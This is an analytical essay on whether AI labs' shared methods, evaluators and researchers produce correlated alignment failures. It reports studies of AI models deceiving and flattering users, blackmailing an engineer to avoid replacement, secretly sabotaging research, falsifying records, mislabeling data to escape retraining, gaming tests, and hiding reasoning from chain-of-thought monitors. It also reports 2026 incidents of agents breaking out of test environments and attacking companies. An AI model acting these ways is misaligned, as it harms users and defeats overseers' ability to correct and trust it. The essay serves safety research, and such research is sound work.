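Training on preferences is now one part of a longer process. OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, drew attention to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program runs the model's code or checks its mathematics, and the result determines the reward. No person rates the answers, so if the reward favours bad ones, Shapira and his co-authors would blame the developer's specification of the check. This method gives developers a different shared weakness, because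 a model can learn to pass a flawed test without doing the task. It also does little for questions that no program can mark, such as whether to apologise to a friend.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also written down how their models should behave, in Claude's constitution and the Model Spec respectively. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) notes that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. The two documents agree on some hard cases. Under both, an AI agent that discovers its user is committing fraud should decline to help but should not secretly warn the victims.

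Labs increasingly train models on the reasons behind such rules. OpenAI has trained its reasoning models to recall and think through its written safety policies before answering. Anthropic trains Claude on documents about its constitution and on answers that explain why one course of action is better than another.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can make models alike even when their developers have never worked together. In 2023, Stanford researchers turned a Llama model into an assistant by training it on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. DeepSeek later used R1's outputs to train small models from the Qwen and Llama families. A developer that trains on a competitor's outputs may reproduce that model's behavior, including its flaws, without knowing what training produced it. Goel and colleagues studied a related case, in which a stronger model is trained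 on a weaker one's answers. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had differed more, so the training seems to supply what the stronger model lacked, presumably making the two more alike.

The labs' training stages now seem at least as similar as they were in 2024, because all the labs started training on checkable tasks within a short time. The labs have probably diverged in the behaviour they train for and in how they teach it. This judgement is tentative because most labs publish less about their training than they did in 2022.

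### Agreement with users

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or good judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. In one test, they asked a factual question and then replied to the answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often gave up correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by as much as 27%. The effect was largest for Llama 2 and smallest for GPT-4.

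The team then checked whether raters had encouraged the behaviour. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparisons in terms of 23 features, such as how truthful or how assertive each answer was. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, although raters favoured truthful answers too. Claude 2's reward model had a similar bias. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included a full explanation, the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

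Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor sycophantic answers. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that a biased reward can cause sycophancy. It doesn't show how biased the frontier labs' own reward models are, because the labs keep them private.

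Sycophancy is still widespread. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). The models sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 people, participants trusted the flattering answers more and rated them more highly, so a lab that trains for user satisfaction has a commercial reason to leave sycophancy uncorrected.

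However, the severity of sycophancy varies a great deal between models. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad. They kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, then started a new conversation in which the user preferred the opposite. Individual models reversed their verdicts in 5% to 56% of cases. The average was 11% for Google's Gemini models, 12% for OpenAI's, 35% for Qwen and 40% for Mistral's.

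A lab's general approach doesn't determine the rate either. Google also makes the Gemma models, and the smallest of the three tested reversed itself 52% of the time, compared with 8% for the middle one. More capable models were generally less sycophantic in this test. *SWAY* (2026) used a different measure of sycophancy and found that Claude models mostly scored well below Llama, Mistral and Gemma. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that Llama gave way to pressure in every language tested and Qwen mainly in English, while a GPT model usually held firm in all of them. RLHF may make every lab's models more sycophantic, but each lab's other choices seem to determine by how much.

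### The blackmail tests

In its 2025 agentic misalignment tests, Anthropic looked for more dangerous behaviour in 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company learns from the messages that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's researchers concluded that this behaviour was not specific to any one company's approach.

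The researchers had deliberately left the models little choice except failure or harm, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Some models also resorted to blackmail less often. In versions of the test that Anthropic adapted for them, OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 12%.

Kutasov and colleagues later concluded that Claude had done this mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with few examples of how to behave as an agent that could send emails and use other tools. Claude therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was continuing a story. Its conduct also improved during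 reinforcement learning, so that stage was probably not the source of the problem.

The fixes support this explanation. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a moral dilemma worked equally well with far less data. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

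*From 8B to Frontier* retested the 2025 scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs for each combination of model, scenario and instructions. It reports blackmail rates of 0–1% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models, even when the models were told that nobody would review their actions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. Models also differed in which scenarios they failed most often. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, blackmailed in 71% of runs but let an executive die in only 4%. Mistral's Ministral 8B leaked confidential documents in 98% of runs and let the executive die in 16%.

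Some of the improvement may be due to models recognising the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a manipulation in all 100 runs, and the training data of models trained since 2025 may include descriptions of it. Even so, labs can diverge widely after starting with the same fault. Anthropic and OpenAI both had models with blackmail rates of 80% or more in 2025 and have since cut the measured rate almost to zero, while some competitors have not.

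In newer scenarios, models from different labs show different faults. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional research project that the AI objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, but ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. When a fictional company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

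Five Claude models and four models from other developers labeled records of an AI refusing its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. When told that a truthful label would train future models not to refuse, the Claude models gave the wrong label in 62–86% of cases, compared with 1–14% for the others. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking labs by these figures, because they developed the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models and chose refusals involving causes that Claude tends to defend.

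### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is another fault that has appeared in models from more than one developer. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The team found a weaker effect in open models, including one from Alibaba.

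These models had already been through the usual post-training, so Dung and Mai conclude that RLHF doesn't prevent the problem, though it may not be the cause. They expect AI feedback to be no better, because it changes the model through the same kind of algorithm.

### Pretraining as a rival explanation

Similar faults may instead come from similar pretraining text. Evidence from Claude's blackmail and research tracing emergent misalignment to "evil" characters support this. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

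Developers of fully open models publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, which allows a more direct test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three such families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Sycophancy was lowest in the base models and generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. But the base models were already prone to some kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's framing of a problem.

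Other research on base models conflicts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models that did not replicate on OpenAI's models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models rarely abandoned a correct answer just because someone challenged it, but post-trained models did.

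RLHF is therefore unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy, though it could still be an indirect one. Developers often use existing assistants to write examples for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o, for instance, generated some of the examples used to train Tülu 3. A new model could learn to flatter from such examples, and the habit might ultimately come from the people who rated another company's model.

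A fault can originate in pretraining but persist because post-training fails to remove it. Claude may have learned from fiction that a threatened AI resorts to blackmail, but better post-training almost eliminated the behaviour without new pretraining. Anthropic was still using RLHF at the time, so RLHF did not make blackmail inevitable. A more likely common cause is that several labs applied a recipe designed for chatbots to agents before they had enough examples of how an agent should behave. Nobody has shown that the other labs also lacked these examples, but it would explain why models from so many developers failed the test in 2025 and why labs could then fix the problem separately.

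## Shared evaluations and shared assessors

Anthropic found the blackmail problem in several labs' models because it ran the same scenarios on all of them. But a shared test that misses a defect in one lab's models will probably miss it in the other labs' models too.

### One test or five

Suppose five labs' models all have the same dangerous defect, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing it. If every lab uses the same test, and it gives the same result everywhere, there is a 20% chance that no lab detects the defect. If each lab uses a different test, and the tests miss independently, the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

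Variety in testing helps even when a single lab's failure would be catastrophic. Each new test is another chance to find a defect, and one discovery can be enough if the lab that makes it warns the others before any of them has an accident. Variety in training methods did badly under this any-failure condition because each new method added another chance of failure.

| Tests | Do labs share findings promptly? | At least one lab stays unaware | All five stay unaware |
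|---|---|---|---|
| One common test | Makes no difference | 20% | 20% |
| Five different tests | Yes | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Five different tests | No | 67% | 0.03% |

If labs keep their findings to themselves, five different tests are much worse than one shared test under the any-failure condition, because each lab then relies on its own test and one of the five will probably miss. If a warning either reaches every lab in time or reaches none, it would have to reach them at least 70% of the time for the five tests to do better than the shared one.

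The 0.03% figure also depends on the tests missing independently, which they probably won't. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the defect is of a kind no existing test can find, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. If each test misses 20% of the time overall, the chance that all five miss is just over 5%. That is more than 150 times the figure for independent tests, but only about a quarter of the figure for the common test.

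Labs that pooled their staff could presumably build a better test than any of them could alone, but it would have to be much better to match several independent tests. If five independent tests each miss a defect 55% of the time, all five will miss it only about 5% of the time, so a single shared test would need a miss rate of about 5% to do as well.

Labs also train their models to pass the tests that matter for release. Suppose the common test catches the defect 80% of the time, but a quarter of the repairs only teach the model to pass. The chance that the defect survives then doubles, from 20% to 40%, and the test no longer detects it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. If every lab trains against the same benchmark, all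 their scores could become uninformative at about the same time.

### Who tests whom

Several labs used the same outside assessors before 2026. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs to test its o3 model. METR is a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could escape human control, and Apollo Research specialises in models that scheme against their developers. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, is the supplier involved in several of the 2026 breaches.

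METR is the assessor with the widest reach. Between February and March 2026, it assessed the AI agents that four of the largest developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were using internally. It followed the same process at all four, so any gap in that process would have affected all four assessments. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

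Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), the METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto what METR publishes.

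OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

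METR works inside both companies, while the other three assessors add perspectives at OpenAI that METR's staff might not have. But the OpenAI assessors mostly examine different things, which protects less than examining the same thing in different ways. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI expects assessors to divide the work by expertise. If four assessors each take a quarter of the risks, only one assessor looks for each defect. If each then misses 20% of the defects in its own quarter, 20% go unnoticed overall. In practice their work overlaps somewhat, since METR and Apollo Research will both look for misbehaviour that arises in training.

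Assessors can also miss the same things for reasons unrelated to their methods, because they all depend on the labs for access. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the four-company assessment and how hard it contested redactions. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has been unusually candid about this, and the ties don't show that it has missed anything. But they are a reason to expect less from a second assessor from the same circle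 than calculations that assume independence would suggest.

A second opinion can be useful even when it only partly disagrees. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from its models' ability to automate AI research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known there was doubt about the threshold.

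### How far a warning travels

By this arithmetic, variety is better only if labs hear about one another's defects, and the terms of these arrangements restrict what they will hear. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can make OpenAI fix a problem but has no evident duty to tell other labs, such as Google, about it. OpenAI's principles for assessors also give a lab time to fix a problem before publication. The delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but another lab with the same defect stays exposed in the meantime.

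Commercial secrecy is a further obstacle. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The details that would let a rival check for the same danger may also help it build a better model. An assessor working inside several labs could in principle pass a warning between them without the details, if its agreements allowed that.

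### Labs that test each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's tests put models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, and OpenAI's o3 did better in them than a Claude model, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic said the exercise was valuable because such scenarios can vary in so many ways that no single team could explore all the useful ones.

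Exchanging tests has an advantage over exchanging findings. If five labs each build a test and all of them run all five, there are five chances to detect a problem in each model, and no lab has to wait for a warning from another. Open-source tools make this easier. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations, and in 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to probe other models for misaligned behaviour. Any lab can use either tool, and anyone can check them for mistakes. But a scoring error in a popular tool would affect everyone who uses it. Labs can also train on a public test, even by accident if descriptions of it get into their pretraining text, as may have happened with the blackmail scenario.

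### Dependence on readable reasoning

Many of these tests and assessors depend on one source of evidence, the chain of thought, in which most leading models write out their reasoning before they act. People or other AI models can read this text for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended monitoring it as a supplement to other safeguards, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

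OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that access to models' reasoning let outside testers identify cases of models scheming or deliberately doing badly on tests, which might not have been visible otherwise. METR read the raw reasoning of models from all four companies in its 2026 assessment. Transluce will read the reasoning of OpenAI's models, and one of Apollo Research's questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion. OpenAI also monitors the chains of thought of its Astra model. If models' written reasoning stopped reflecting what they were doing, assessors that otherwise differ could all start to miss the same problems.

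There are signs that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. But by December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had found that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. Models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps, and recent ones are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these changes came faster than they had expected. In the tests, the institute explicitly told models what they could leave out, so the results don't show how often models hide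 anything in ordinary use.

The probable causes of weaker chain-of-thought monitoring make it a particularly bad case of correlation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' outputs can increase their control over what they write. Every frontier lab uses reinforcement learning and is trying to improve its models' predictions, so ordinary progress may be enough to make monitoring worse at all of them, even if no lab copies another's mistake.

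To escape this dependence on written reasoning, a lab would need an assessor who uses different evidence, such as a model's actions or internal activity, rather than another who reads the same text. Goodfire's work at OpenAI uses internal activity, so it probably depends least on written reasoning. But the UK institute doesn't think that other methods can fully replace readable reasoning yet. Even monitors that look at actions are often AI models, which tend to share blind spots with the models they check.

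In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer calls monitoring "the most urgent place to start" for industry standards. With a common minimum level of monitorability, no lab could get ahead by making its model's reasoning harder to read. But monitorability is difficult to measure. OpenAI's November study measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, which the company describes as imperfect proxies for monitorability. If labs trained their models to score well on such proxies, the minimum could become another shared test that misses the same problems at every lab.

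### Did the 2026 breaches have one cause?

There were other breaches besides those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini left a third party's test environment and hacked several companies. It also reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and that independent researchers discovered the attack only later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an incident during its own testing.

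The immediate causes were only partly the same. Irregular's misconfigured environment was a clear common-mode failure, but the Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own internal testing. Using a different supplier could have spared labs the misconfiguration but would not have prevented the breach.

There may still have been an earlier common cause. All these testers gave capable agents difficult tasks and relied on the environment to contain them. Several labs' models became better at hacking within a few months of one another, which could have made weaknesses that were harmless with older models dangerous everywhere at once, much as race T made Texas cytoplasm dangerous. This explanation fits the timing, but nobody has tested it.

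The labs also shared a gap in the timing of their tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. Even very different tests will all miss a danger if the labs run them only after it has passed.

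The labs' responses have made them more alike in some ways. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then both promised to embed outside evaluators and chose METR, but their versions differ considerably. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that OpenAI's assessors have narrow access, since they can talk only to certain employees and can't see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet.

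### What common tests are good for

If every lab uses its own tests, nobody can tell which lab's models are safest. A score of 95% on one lab's refusal test and 80% on another's may mean only that the second test is harder. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access, as EconoTimes reports. Another team can check a surprising result only by running the same test again. The UK institute also had to track the same properties from one model to the next to see that models were getting harder to monitor.

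Using one assessor doesn't guarantee comparisons between companies. METR followed the same process at four companies but deliberately avoided inviting comparisons of their capabilities or safety. All four were therefore exposed to any gap in METR's method, and the public didn't get the comparisons that are one of the main benefits of a shared method.

Common tests also make it harder for a lab to shop around for a lenient assessor. Suppose a lab with a defective model can ask five independent assessors, each with a 20% chance of missing the defect, and publish whichever report it likes. It has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report, compared with 20% if every assessor has to use the same test. If the lab had to publish all five independent reports, there would be only a 0.03% chance that every assessor missed the defect.

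Labs have had some control over which outside assessments become public. OpenAI's 2025 terms required assessors to submit their publications for its approval, and METR's four-company assessment let any company withdraw without public notice before it had approved the use of its private information. No company is known to have abused either arrangement. One remedy is a common test. Another is to require that every commissioned assessment be published with security details removed, which would leave assessors free to use different methods. The industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might also certify auditors.

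Assessors can agree on the conditions of their work without agreeing on how to test a model. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. If other assessors do the same, readers can compare how much each could see, even where their tests have nothing in common.

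## Similar thinking among alignment researchers

Even when labs choose their methods and assessors separately, the people choosing may think alike. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often attend the same training programmes, depend on the same donors and read the same online forums. If they have all picked up the same mistaken assumption, their separate choices may still lead to correlated failures. For example, they might all wrongly assume that a model planning something harmful will usually mention it in its written reasoning, which many monitors and assessors already depend on.

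### Training, money and hiring

About 125 alignment researchers answered a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most respondents were under 30 and 84% were male. About 55% leaned progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. Respondents favoured evaluations and interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) and were least excited about theoretical work. They also predicted one another's preferences accurately.

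Almost all the survey's respondents came through a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, so the survey can't show how many researchers never read it. Age and politics are also weak evidence about whether two people will make the same technical mistake. It is more telling that respondents generally doubted that current research covered the plausible approaches well, although AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches, had a stake in that finding.

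Most AI safety funding outside the labs comes from one grantmaker. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists about $566 million in AI safety giving for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million, or 72%. Its expected share for 2026 is lower, at about 54%, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $250 million. These shares are rough. The list counts some money twice because funders give through one another, and it leaves out what labs spend on their own safety teams.

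The funders are also less independent than they appear. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he helps fund a newer grantmaker, Lightcone Commons. Different people choose each funder's grants, so applicants rejected by one can still try the others. But *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that concentration also depends on how heavily grantees rely on a funder. A researcher with only one likely funder has a reason to propose work that the funder already favours.

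Many researchers enter the field through MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs them with experienced mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* counts 446 fellows over four years and says about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, which would be roughly 360 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 1,100 full-time workers, which would make MATS alumni about a third of it. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, suggests the field could have as many as 4,000, in which case their share would be under a tenth.

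The programme's mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The last three are among the four assessors that OpenAI named in November 2026, so most of those assessors help to train people who may go on to work at the labs. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, fellows who work with Anthropic's mentors often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Anthropic also has its own fellowship, and over 35% of its past fellows have joined the company full-time. The share of Anthropic's safety staff who were once fellows would be better evidence of a common background, but there seem to be no published numbers on this for any lab.

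Hiring can narrow the range of ideas further. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* inferred from interviews that employers would rather independent researchers contributed to established lines of work than developed new ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Kidd, suggests that demand is starting to change as organisations grow and AI agents take over some of the engineering.

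### The people outside the circle

Some critics object more to alignment researchers' authority than to their similarity. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that technologists alone should not decide which risks count or whose values AI should follow.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers into safety, which covers uncontrollable or deceptive systems, and ethics, which covers present harms such as bias. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs from opposite groups, compared with 21.5% with the group labels shuffled at random.

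This separation could matter for correlated failures because the two groups look for faults in different ways. Safety researchers often attack a model to provoke a catastrophic failure, while ethics researchers audit how systems affect the people who use them or are subject to their decisions. A lab that hires from only one group may miss faults the other would have checked for.

But the 83% figure makes the division look cleaner than it is. About half the authors in the network had a mixed record, and the sorting relied on lists of keywords. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups, but the share was 53% even when authors were labeled at random. The study leaves out preprints and company reports, where labs publish much of their safety work, and it doesn't measure how much safety researchers agree with one another.

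The wider AI safety literature is more varied than the work of researchers close to the labs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, mapped the terms used in peer-reviewed AI safety papers. They found clusters of work on trust and accountability, on controlling machines safely in uncertain environments, and on cybersecurity, and they regard AI safety as a natural extension of older safety engineering. If they are right, labs may be able to find existing ideas that differ from their own by reading and hiring more widely.

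### Why some people should use the weaker method

Each researcher may have good reason to choose the most promising method, but the field can suffer if they all choose it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from their work.

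In his model, N researchers divide themselves between two methods, at most one of which will work. If n people use the stronger method, their chance of success is p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p₁ is the chance they would have with unlimited staff, and k is how quickly additional people help. The weaker method follows the same formula with a lower limit, p₂. The field as a whole is most likely to succeed when the number using the stronger method is

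n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose p₁ is 60%, p₂ is 30%, k is 0.1 and there are 20 researchers. If they all use the stronger method, they have a 52% chance of success. If 13 use it and seven use the weaker one, the chance rises to 59%, because the last few people add little to a well-staffed method. With these figures, though, a field of seven or fewer people should put everyone on the stronger method. Small fields have even less reason to split up if a method makes little progress until enough researchers work on it.

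Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer when they find one, but in alignment, recognising it is often the hard part. A method that makes a model safe and a method that teaches it to hide its goals may produce the same test results. If the 13 researchers wrongly announce success, labs may adopt their method before the other seven have finished. The seven would then help most if their work also provided a new way to test the first group's method.

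Personal ambition will not necessarily produce a good division of labour either. In some models, scientists who want credit for being first move to less crowded methods. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes his work with Ryan Muldoon, in which slightly weakening two assumptions undermined this result.

### How good communication can end a search too early

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. The new treatment is better, but the researchers don't know that, and they put the chance of it at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that seems better to them, so only the last two test the new one.

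By bad luck, both tests go poorly. Each gives a result that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The researchers share both results and correctly update their estimates, which fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to 56%, and she would have run another test.

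Zollman then simulated larger groups. Groups settled on an answer much faster when everyone saw everyone else's results, but they found the better treatment more often when each person saw only two neighbours' results, because a run of bad luck then affected only part of the group. He also tried every possible network of three to six people and found the same general trade-off between speed and reliability.

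Telling other labs about a failure can help or do harm, depending on the kind of failure. If a lab reports that its test environment has a hole, others can close the same hole in theirs. If it reports that a new alignment method did badly in an early trial, every lab may drop the method. That loss comes from everyone reacting in the same way, so a funder could keep the results public and pay one team to continue.

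Limited communication also seems to help only with difficult problems, in which researchers are few, data are scarce or the options are nearly equal, as Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Alignment may well be such a problem. But Wu and O'Connor warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a theory that works. That delay could be harmful for labs that expect dangerous models soon.

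Researchers can also copy one another's conclusions without seeing the evidence. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then publicly guesses the main colour. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the first three people have all guessed red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so your two draws together are either evenly split or mostly red. You sensibly guess red too. The second and third people may have reasoned the same way, as may everyone after you, so a long run of agreement can reflect little more than one person's three marbles.

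AE Studio's 2024 survey suggests that alignment researchers can also misjudge what most of their field believes. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Someone who deferred to the field's apparent view would therefore have adopted a view that most respondents didn't hold.

### Diversity against ability

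Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 that many people cite as proof that a diverse group can beat a group of the best individuals. Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can only turn the 1-point and 2-point solutions into the 3-point one, and Ben can only turn the 3-point solution into the 4-point one. Starting from a random solution, Ann averages 3.25 points and Ben 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 3.25, but Ann and Ben together always reach 4.

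The theorem extends this to large groups. Under certain conditions, if the pool of problem solvers is big enough, a sufficiently large random group from it will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best individuals.

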